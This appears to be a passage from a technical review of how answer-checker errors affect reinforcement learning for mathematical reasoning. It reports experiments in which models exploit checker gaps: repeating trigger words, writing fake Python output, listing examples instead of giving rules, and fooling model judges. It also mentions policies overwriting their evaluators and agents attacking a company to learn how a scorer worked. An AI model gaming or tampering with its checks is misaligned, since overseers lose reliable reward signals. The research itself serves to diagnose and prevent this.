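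Larger runs reach rarer answers. Huang and colleagues used 1,024 problems per step and eight attempts at each.

| Training run | Attempts | Expected hits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 500 steps | 128,000 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Huang and colleagues, 450 steps | 3,686,400 | 3.7 | 97% |
| Huang and colleagues, 700 steps | 5,734,400 | 5.7 | 99.7% |

A single false positive can get a large advantage if every other answer in its group is rejected. In a group of G answers, that advantage is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four and 2.65 for a group of eight. The advantage is much smaller if the policy also solves the problem most of the time. In a group of 16 with twelve right answers, one false positive and three rejected answers, the false positive's advantage is √(3/13) ≈ 0.48.

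Even with a large advantage, one hit doesn't make a rare answer common. Huang and colleagues clipped their updates, so that a token gets no further reinforcement within a step once its probability has risen by 28%. If an answer is rare because of one unlikely token, a single hit raises its probability from 10⁻⁶ to roughly 1.28 × 10⁻⁶, and reaching 1% would take nearly forty such increases. An answer that is rare because of ten unlikely tokens can become more likely faster, since one update can raise the probabilities of all ten and multiply the answer's probability by up to 1.28¹⁰ ≈ 12. Training on other answers can also raise or lower these probabilities.

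### From rare expressions to common habits

A policy in training could not realistically write the expression that encodes the halting problem, which takes around 23,000 characters, or perhaps 8,000 tokens. Even if the policy chose each token correctly with probability 99%, it would write the whole expression with probability 0.99⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁵. The expression would also exceed the 2,048-token limit that Egashira and colleagues set on responses.

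Off-by-one errors are far more common. Suppose a tenth of the problems have answers of 10,000 or more, and one attempt in a hundred at these problems is off by one. A run of 128,000 attempts then contains 128 such errors, and a checker with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts them all, as Xin found. Even without encouragement, language models also write formulas that fail for negative x and leave integrals unevaluated. If one attempt in a thousand ends in an unevaluated integral, the run contains another 128 errors.

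A policy needs luck or skill to get a decimal estimate accepted. If its guesses were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference value, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would accept about one in 5,000, or 26 in the whole run. But a lucky guess of 0.7854 doesn't help on the next problem, and Egashira and colleagues showed the model each problem only once. Training can therefore reinforce only habits that work on many problems, such as estimating an integral numerically instead of solving it.

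### Competing with the right answer

A false positive that the policy does sample still has to compete with other accepted answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about training with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives answer y to problem x with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

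where r is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted answer to the same problem grows by the same factor. If the policy initially wrote 2 ten thousand times as often as 2.000000001, it would still do so at the end.

In practice, training often uses no such penalty; Huang and colleagues, for example, set it to zero. For a policy with separate parameters for each problem, Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio π₁/π₂ between two accepted answers changes at a rate proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V), where V is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. The more common answer therefore becomes more common relative to the rarer one. This reduces the relative frequency of a rare wrong answer such as 2.000000001, but the formula does not depend on which answer is right. If a policy finds an acceptable decimal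 for a hard integral in 10% of attempts and the closed form in 1%, the ratio of decimals to closed forms grows.

Language models use the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one problem also changes the answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this with a network that had about 100,000 parameters and multiplied single digits. For each of 64 problems, their checker accepted the right product and one wrong two-digit answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong.

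When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% in the main set-up, though runs varied widely, and it rose by 66 percentage points under GRPO with groups of eight. When the checker rejects an answer on one problem, training makes that answer less likely on the other problems too, and when the checker accepts it, training makes it more likely.

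By analogy, training should suppress 355/113, which passes only when the reference is π or close to it. A tolerance that accepts decimal estimates of every real constant would be more dangerous. Off-by-one errors pose an intermediate risk, because the same checker accepts them when the answer is above 10,000 but rejects them when it is below. The analogy is loose. In the experiment, a shared error was an identical string, not a shared method, and the researchers had planted it in the network's earlier training. At the two highest learning rates in the main set-up, training also amplified wrong answers that passed on only one problem.

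Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of false positives, right answers and rejected answers, respectively. In an idealized model of training without sampling noise or false negatives, q grows exactly when

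$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The term with q measures the effect of rewarding false positives that the policy already writes. It is close to zero while they are rare, unless the directions differ enormously. Rare false positives therefore become more common mainly if the other term is positive, meaning that the changes favoring right answers over rejected ones also favor false positives over right answers. Once false positives are common, their own reward helps sustain them.

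### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues tested how policies respond to particular errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker. The policies had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, using four attempts per problem. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect checker.

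The table gives the percentage of right answers after training, on 500 new problems with 16 attempts at each.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts a relative error below 0.1 | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts a relative error below 1 | 66.9 | 50.8 |
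| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive words that fooled the language detector. A policy can evidently change the form of its answers a great deal to get a reward.

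Acceptance errors that the models could trigger did lasting damage. When "Certainly" was rewarded, accuracy rose and then stalled below its normal level. When "python" was rewarded, accuracy collapsed. The models wrote Python code and made up its output, rather than just inserting the word into their usual solutions, and the reward reinforced this whole approach.

To predict which outcome a trigger would have, Egashira and colleagues defined its conditional advantage. They took all responses containing the trigger, computed the advantage each would have received from a perfect checker, and averaged the results. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others. They then ran a separate training experiment for each of several dozen three-word phrases, including these four:

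| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrase "Reason step by" came from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared half as often, and the model stopped writing it before the false reward could reinforce it. "Add the first" was as uncommon as "Let me verify", but it spread because it accompanied correct solutions, much as Moya and colleagues' condition would predict.

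Even the less common phrases appeared in about one response in twenty, 50,000 times as often as a one-in-a-million answer. The best evidence on very rare triggers comes from a model that never wrote one. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, rewarding "python" had no visible effect. The word never appeared during training, so the false positive rate stayed at zero. The same gap in the checker had destroyed the accuracy of the other two models.

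### Does the danger of a tolerance shrink with its size?

The tolerance experiment is closest to what real answer checkers do. For a reference of 1043.9201, a relative tolerance of 0.1 accepts anything from about 940 to 1,148, and a tolerance of 1 accepts anything between 0 and about 2,088. By about step 50, or after 12,800 attempts, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer that the models still wrote (a false positive rate close to 1). Most groups then contained only accepted answers, which provided no signal, and training stalled.

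Accuracy didn't collapse, because learning to come close to the right answer is partly the same as learning to find it. Egashira and colleagues then halved the interval by accepting errors on only one side of the reference. Such a checker accepts fewer wrong answers at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because a one-sided interval moves the safest target away from the right answer. With an interval centred on the reference, a policy that makes small arithmetic errors does best by aiming at the right answer. If the checker accepts only values between 1,044 and 1,148, the policy does best by aiming near 1,096, which is wrong by about 5%.

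Real checkers are much stricter than a tolerance of 0.1. `math_equal`, for example, uses 10⁻⁴. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at this tolerance, and training still plateaued. At looser tolerances, it collapsed. They suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding these did little to improve it.

So a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ can be harmful in training, at least for one small model on one task. But decimal sums are an unusually favorable setting for approximate answers. For the reference 1043.9201, this tolerance permits an error of about 0.104, so a policy can round to 1044 and ignore the decimals altogether. Most mathematics datasets contain shorter answers. If the reference is a positive whole number below 10,000, no other whole number passes. If it is 1/3, a wrong fraction a/b differs from it by at least 1/(3b), because

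$$\left|\frac ab-\frac13\right|=\frac{|3a-b|}{3b}$$

and 3a − b is a nonzero integer. The relative error is at least 1/b, so the wrong fraction can pass only if its denominator is about 10,000 or more. Policies rarely write such fractions by mistake.

Whether the result transfers therefore depends more on the share of wrong answers that fall within the tolerance than on the tolerance itself. That share is probably tiny for competition problems with small whole-number answers. It could be large for physics calculations, definite integrals and counting problems with answers in the millions.

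Two further experiments suggest which errors a policy cannot easily exploit even if it encounters them often. In one, the checker accepted wrong answers whenever the response's length fell within a set interval. In most versions the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 and the errors only delayed training, presumably because a model has trouble controlling the exact length of its responses. Intervals were easier to hit if they were wider or around 300, which is close to the average response length under a perfect checker.

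In the other experiment, the word "python" earned a false reward only some of the time. When it did so 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed permanently, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the word at all. This is encouraging for checkers that test functions at unpredictable random points, because a wrong formula that passes only occasionally gives a policy less to learn from than one that passes every time. The same applies to verdicts that depend on whether a busy computer finishes before a time limit.

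### What happened with real checkers

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of math problems, and compared several checkers. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o independently judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems to find out whether the rewards were deserved.

Some outside judgment of this kind is necessary because, as Moya and colleagues prove, the training record alone cannot show whether the checker accepted wrong answers. The same problems, responses and rewards could come from a run in which every accepted answer is right or from one in which some are wrong. Neither rising rewards nor more verdicts from the same checker can distinguish the two cases.

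The rule-based checker in these runs was Math-Verify, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout. It had also rarely accepted wrong answers in the static tests. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was 99.5% on DeepScaleR and 98.8% on Skywork-OR1, a harder collection. Its recall, the share of right answers it accepted, was 93.5% on DeepScaleR and 87.7% on Skywork-OR1.

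Even at 99.5% precision, a policy can sample many false positives. If the checker accepted half of the 8,192 attempts in each step at that precision, about 20 of the accepted answers would be wrong, or some 9,000 by step 450. Some of these would be labeling mistakes by GPT-4o, which supplied the labels for the static tests, rather than real false positives. But the policy probably did sample some real ones and did not learn to exploit them, perhaps because they had too little in common.

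Model judges did worse. Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with a small language model that rechecked the answers Math-Verify had rejected. They used this model either as released or after further training to recognize equivalent answers. The training raised its average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on those difficult cases, but it also made the judge easier to exploit.

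| Checker, on DeepScaleR | Average score on six benchmarks | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | No |
| Math-Verify plus the released judge | 57.3 | No |
| Math-Verify plus the further-trained judge | 55.6 | Yes, from about step 450 |

The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate the damage at the end of the exploited run. The same judge failed at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on a collection of general science questions. The hybrid with the released judge scored 2.3 points higher than Math-Verify alone but took 25.7% more training time.

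In a separate test, the released judge accepted 23.6% of wrong answers consisting of empty symbols, compared with 29.5% for the further-trained version. Yet the policy exploited only the further-trained judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the released one. If so, a run without exploitation does not show that the checker would withstand a stronger policy.

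The result for Math-Verify also may not hold for every rule-based checker. The Qwen team's checker had near-perfect precision in the static tests, but Huang and colleagues didn't report a training run with it, and Math-Verify lacks that checker's relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

### Fifty-eight studies, mostly of one model family

In their October 2026 review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. They call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This is close to a reachable false positive, which is one that the policy samples that often.

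Random errors are often surprisingly harmless. In one study they review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 although the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% for accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Other studies involved unplanted errors, with very different outcomes:

| Source of the reward | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A language model judge that accepted stock opening phrases | 94% of responses became "Thought Process:" |
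| A language model judge with yes-or-no verdicts | 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty responses |
| Incomplete tests for computer programs | Inflated training reward, but no growth in false positives over 800 steps |
| An evaluator that the policy could overwrite | One model cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of problems |

Training does not always amplify a gap, as the incomplete tests show. Their false positives differed from task to task, and Li and colleagues hypothesize that this kept the policy from learning a general trick.

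Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes includes no case of a policy exploiting an unplanted equality error in a mathematical answer checker. The nearest known case is *LADDER*, where an integral checker wrongly accepted trivial answers from models in early iterations. The absence of other cases is only mildly reassuring. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Qwen2.5-Math's training data may also have included MATH-500, in which case even meaningless rewards could appear to improve the model. Developers of the largest models may have seen other behavior and not published it.

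### A logic checker that did its job

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents a policy exploiting a deterministic checker that had no planted error. In each task, the policy gets a description of several trains and their cars, along with which trains go east, and must give a rule that explains why. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer would be "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the task, so it also accepts "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which only repeats the examples.

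Helff and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B against this checker for about 500 steps. At first, its reward rose with its score on a stricter test, which applied each rule to the same trains under new names. The two diverged around step 250, and by the end the reward was about 3.5 points higher than the stricter score on a 10-point scale. An otherwise identical run that used the stricter test as its reward showed almost no gap, so the laxer checker led the policy to repeat the examples.

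The checker made no error by its own standard, because every listed direction was correct. As with a copied integral, the question already contains everything needed for a passing answer, and the trick works on every problem of this kind.

Helff and colleagues also gave the tasks to models that others had trained. OLMo-3-32B never repeated the examples in 1,000 tasks, but OLMo-3.1-32B, which had more reinforcement learning, did so 13 times. For GPT-5 mini, the count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Across all models, more than 90% of these answers were to tasks in the harder half. GPT-5 gave four, while the much weaker GPT-5 nano gave more than 360.

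These comparisons are less conclusive than the training experiment because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. They also acknowledge that they studied only one type of logic task, so their findings may not apply to mathematics. But the pattern fits the way group advantages are calculated, since a false positive has the most effect when honest attempts fail.

### What a stronger policy changes

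More capable policies do not necessarily exploit the checker more. GPT-5 had less need to list the trains because it could often find the rule, and when a policy can solve a problem in all sixteen attempts, no accepted answer earns an advantage, whether it is correct or a false positive. But developers usually respond to progress by choosing harder problems, which brings back groups in which a false positive can be the only accepted answer.

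Harder problems also expose more false negatives. Math-Verify's average recall fell to 92% on answers from two stronger reasoning models, well below its recall on weaker ones. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that only the stronger models solve the problems with complicated answers. In one example, a checker rejected

$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$$

because the reference was written as C with the indices n and 4, the number of ways to choose four things from n. The two are equal, and comparing them takes only a little algebra once a program understands the notation. On general science questions, the recall of three rule-based checkers ranged from 35% to 58%.

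A checker that rejects correct answers can push a policy toward wrong ones. If `math_equal` can't parse a correct closed form but accepts a decimal within its tolerance, the decimal gets a positive advantage and the closed form a negative one. A policy could then learn to estimate even on problems it can solve. No study has tested this combination in training, but Gupta and Joshi report that policies able to tamper with their evaluator did so most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

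Access to software would make estimating much easier. A policy that can run Python could use SymPy to compute 15 digits of most ordinary definite integrals, far more than a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ requires. It could also search for a closed form that fits those digits, which might give the right answer without a derivation. Searching for flaws in the equality test would be less useful, since the policy would need to know the reference value already to produce a false positive such as the reference plus 10⁻⁹.

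A policy could also have learned how common graders work, because the code of the PRM800K grader, `math_equal` and Math-Verify is public and may well be in the training data of recent models. A policy that had learned a grader's tolerance could compute only as many digits as it needed, and one that had learned how the grader treats integrals might predict that a copied question would pass. None of the training studies described here tests whether policies use such information. But METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents attacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that they seemed to do so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

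The most serious possibility is that a policy might interfere with the checker directly instead of looking for a wrong answer that passes the equality test. A carelessly built checker could allow this because SymPy's parser can execute code in a string. Policies have learned to overwrite their evaluators in programming tasks, where they had the access to do so. For agents that work with tools over many steps, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers but no studies of training.

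## Which changes to a checker close the gaps, and what do they cost?

### Asking only for whole numbers

The easiest way to avoid comparing complicated answers is to ask only for simple ones. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, used a dataset of about 17,000 problems from the web and competition sites, all with integer answers. If a problem's original answer wasn't an integer, a language model rewrote the question. For example, if the answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c, so (1 + √5)/2 became 8.

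A program can compare integers exactly without a simplifier, as long as the designer also removes any relative tolerance. Integer answers contain no variables, so domain errors mostly disappear. The checker also rejects a copied integral, because it isn't written as an integer.

The conversion adds its own errors. The wrong answer (2 + √3)/3 also gives 8, so it earns the full reward. The expression (2 + √20)/4 is a correct way to write the golden ratio but gives 26, so the question has to specify the form of the fraction. Guessing also becomes easier. If the answers were spread evenly from 1 to 100, one blind guess in a hundred would be right.

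Some answers have no good integer substitute. A question could ask for the sum of an interval's endpoints, but (0, 1) and [0, 1] would both give 1, so the policy would get no extra reward for distinguishing the two intervals. Similarly, a question that asks for a function's value at one point gives no extra reward for getting the whole formula right.

The loss may be smaller than it sounds. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) generated problems on the same topics with different answer types and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each type separately. The "mathematical objects" are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions.

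| Answers in the training data | Score on problems with object answers | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.31 | 13.31 |
| Mathematical objects | 29.66 | 31.80 |
| Numbers | 27.34 | 31.19 |
| Multiple choice | 24.96 | 25.15 |

Training on problems with numerical answers lowered the score on problems with object answers by only 2.3 points. The numerical answers included fractions and decimals, so this restriction was looser than the one in *DAPO*. Training on multiple-choice problems gave worse results, probably because a policy can work backwards from the options.

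Xu and colleagues got a less favorable result for easily checked answers. On HardVerify-Math, their set of 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% after training on easily checked answers and 58.6% after training on problems whose right answers the checker often rejects. Both runs used the same rule-based checker for rewards, but the training sets also differed in source and difficulty, so the comparison with matched topics is better evidence about the effect of answer type.

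### Comparing numbers with guaranteed bounds

If answers must include constants such as π/4, a designer can replace the tolerance with interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed bounds on each value. For example, `math_equal` wrongly accepts 0.7854 for π/4. If π is bounded between 3.14159 and 3.14160, π/4 lies between 0.7853975 and 0.7854, so the program can't yet rule out equality. With one more digit of π, the upper bound drops to 0.78539825, and the program can reject 0.7854 with certainty.

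Because intervals alone can never confirm equality, Fredrik Johansson's library Calcium combines them with exact algebra. It stores a number as an expression in a few basic constants, such as π or √2, together with algebraic relations that it has found between them. Its tests return true, false or unknown. For 0.7854 and π/4, the difference is

$$\frac{\pi}{4}-0.7854=\frac{1250\pi-3927}{5000}$$

and the bounds on π show that this isn't zero, so the verdict is false.

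Calcium should return true for the correct answer arctan(1/2) + arctan(1/3). The two arctangents are the angles of the complex numbers 2 + i and 3 + i, and multiplying complex numbers adds their angles. The product is 5 + 5i, whose angle is π/4. Calcium can rewrite arctangents as logarithms of complex numbers, which turns the identity into the kind of relation it searches for. A checker that uses Calcium could then accept the arctangent sum and reject 0.7854, whereas `math_equal` accepts both and the PRM800K grader rejects both.

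The checker can still return "unknown", for instance when two expressions with nested exponentials agree to more digits than it computes. Treating "unknown" as a rejection keeps the checker sound.

Exact evaluation also catches many domain errors, such as simplifying √(x²) to x, if someone stores a domain with every reference answer. Catching a mismatch at a single point, such as the one between x²/x and x at x = 0, requires a separate test for zero denominators.

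The dataset would also need a rounding rule for each problem, because an exact test rejects 0.785 even when the question asks for three decimal places. Better arithmetic doesn't help with stray full stops or LaTeX that the parser can't read, which caused most of the false negatives in Xin's audit. It may even make the checker more reliably reward answers that copy the question. No one seems to have measured how better arithmetic affects training. Gupta and Joshi sort the remedies in their 58 studies into ten families, and none of them is exact or interval arithmetic.

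### Requiring a proof

A checker could require a formal proof that the submission equals the reference. In the proof assistant Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every step, so a numerical coincidence or a persuasive explanation can't pass as a proof. But the policy doesn't know the reference answer, so either a separate program must search for a proof of equality or the policy must prove that its answer solves the original problem. The checker would reject correct answers that lack a proof, producing false negatives.

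The larger risk is that the formal statement doesn't express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that the kernel can't detect this, because it checks only that the proof establishes the statement. They cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including some statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. A system that automatically translated answers into Lean and then proved them reached a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong. Math-Verify's precision was about 99% in Huang and colleagues' static tests, though on different problems.

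A formal statement that two formulas are equal is much shorter than a translation of a whole problem, but it can still go wrong. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, gives functions a value even where textbooks leave them undefined. It sets x/0 to 0 and the logarithm of a negative number to the logarithm of its absolute value. With these conventions, x²/x = x and ln(x²) = 2 ln x are theorems for every real x. Unless the statement includes explicit conditions on x, a valid proof would certify two of the domain errors that SymPy also misses.

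Requiring a proof may not stop a policy from copying the question either. If the statement to prove is "this integral equals the submitted answer" and the policy submits the integral itself, the proof takes one step.

Lean has already been used for rewards in training, though for a different purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses no reference answers. It takes the policy's most common answer and uses it for rewards only if Lean can verify it. One model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers.

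Proof search is slow, so a designer might want to run it on only some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth step meant that learning was delayed instead of plateauing. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

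None of these remedies helps much with correct answers in unusual notation. For these, Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes the problem, the reference answer and the submitted answer, and returns "True" or "False". The training program runs TinyV only on answers that the rule-based checker has rejected, and this adds about 6% to the training time.

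In the researchers' data, 38.5% of the responses that the rule-based checker rejected were correct. Two larger models had to agree that each one was correct, and the researchers found only one mistake when they checked 200 by hand. Early in training, the rule-based checker rejected every attempt on about 50% of problems, but the larger models found a correct answer on all but 35%. On about 15% of problems, therefore, the policy learned nothing from GRPO even though it had answered correctly at least once.

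Adding TinyV raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 57.2% to 60.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The conditions favored TinyV, because Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which the rule-based checker was known to reject correct answers.

Cai and colleagues tried TinyV on DeepScaleR, where most answers are easier to check. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks.

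| Model | Rules only | Rules, then TinyV | Model judge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 29.6 |

TinyV lowered the scores of three of the four models. A likely reason is that few right answers had been wrongly rejected, so it had little to correct, but it still checked every wrong answer.

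Suppose the rules reject all wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, and the second checker accepts 90% of the right answers it receives and 5% of the wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 attempts are right, the second checker accepts 45 more right answers and 25 wrong ones, so about 5% of all accepted answers are wrong. If only 10 of 1,000 are right, it accepts about one more right answer and about 50 wrong ones, so 83% of all accepted answers are wrong. Problems this hard are also the ones on which GRPO gives an accepted answer the largest advantage.

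Trading false negatives for false positives is worse than their counts alone suggest. A policy can respond to a false negative by writing its answer more plainly. A language model's false positives often depend on wording, which the policy controls, and Huang and colleagues saw a policy exploit a judge used as a second checker. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false positive rate. A second checker also can't remove tolerance or domain errors, because it checks only the answers that the rules rejected.

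Training the judge on inputs that fool it helps somewhat. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found inputs that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Graded scores within the rules' verdicts

Tao and colleagues limit how much a model's opinion can count. Their method, HERO, takes a graded score from a reward model and rescales it separately among the accepted and the rejected attempts at a problem. If u runs from 0 for the lowest score in its group to 1 for the highest, the reward is

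$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the rules reject the answer}\\[2pt] 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if the rules accept it}\end{cases}$$

With α and β both set to 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore always gets a lower reward than an accepted one, however high the reward model scores it.

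The same limit prevents HERO from fully repairing false negatives. If the rules accept one of four attempts and wrongly reject another, the rejected correct answer gets a reward of at most 0.05. This is below the group's average of about 0.24, so the update still makes that answer less likely.

HERO makes more of a difference when the rules reject every attempt. Ordinary GRPO then provides no training signal, but HERO still ranks the attempts with its reward model. If the training code divides by the group's standard deviation, it scales rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 up to the usual size, so the reward model alone determines a full-sized update. Reward models are unreliable here. At a threshold that accepted 84.2% of right answers on HardVerify-Math, HERO's reward model also accepted 33.5% of wrong ones.

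Even so, the results were good. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time. Each cell shows the average on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, followed by the average on two with hard-to-check answers.

| Training problems | Rules only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
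| Mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO performed best in every row, and replacing its reward model with one ten times as large made little difference. Training on easily checked answers also gave the best results on hard-to-check ones, which again suggests that skills learned from simple answers can carry over to complicated ones.

### When the answers are mathematical objects

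Rule-based checking is weakest on answers like those in the Principia Collection, a set of 248,748 graduate-level problems that Aggarwal and colleagues generated in March 2026. The answers are all mathematical objects. Math-Verify rejected −4in when the reference was −4ni with an upright i, and rejected an infinite product because its index was called m instead of n. Neither comparison is difficult once a program has parsed the notation correctly.

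The researchers compared checkers on 200 pairs of answers where Math-Verify disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Two people judged each pair and agreed with each other on 168. Math-Verify was right about only 10 of these, or 5.95%. This figure doesn't measure its general accuracy, because the test includes only disagreements.

The published precision and recall show that Math-Verify wrongly rejected 70 pairs and wrongly accepted 88. In earlier tests it almost never accepted wrong answers, but those tests mostly involved simpler answers. The sample doesn't show how common wrong acceptances are.

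Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three different checkers. The model scored 13.31 before training.

| Checker | After training on DeepScaleR | After training on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of checker hardly mattered for DeepScaleR's simple answers but made a large difference for mathematical objects. Among the 168 pairs, the two model judges each accepted 69 right answers, but general-verifier also accepted 14 wrong ones, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted two. The policy trained with general-verifier ended up worse than it started, possibly because it exploited false positives, although the scores alone can't prove this.

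GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage as a judge because it also produced the reference answers, by majority vote over eight attempts. If it consistently makes the same mistake on a problem, the reference answer contains that mistake and the judge is likely to reward it. It also took a lot of compute to run. With 256 problems per step and 32 attempts at each, a judge must give 8,192 verdicts per step, or about 8 million in 1,000 steps.

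### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues leave the checker alone and change how training uses its verdicts. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward R̃ with

$$\hat R=\frac{\tilde R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

With a false positive rate ρ₀ of 2% and a false negative rate ρ₁ of 10%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.98/0.88 ≈ 1.11 and a rejected one gets −0.02/0.88 ≈ −0.02. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The program has to apply this correction after GRPO's normalization, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

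The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1, here 0.1 and −0.9. A right answer's average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a wrong one's is −0.88. Training therefore penalizes wrong answers and, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes right ones, which changes the policy in the same direction as accurate rewards would.

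The program estimates the false negative rate by sending a random sample of rejections to TinyV. If the rules accept 900 answers and TinyV approves 10 in a 10% sample of the rejections, there are probably about 100 false negatives, so the rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. With this estimate, all four models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher with the forward correction than with the rules alone, including the three that TinyV's direct verdicts had made worse.

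Both corrections assume that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose the policy finds a wrong answer that always passes. The backward correction gives it 1.11, compared with an average of 1 for a right answer, and the forward correction gives it 0.1, compared with an average of 0. Both corrections therefore favor the wrong answer over a right one, because they apply an average error rate to an answer that always passes.

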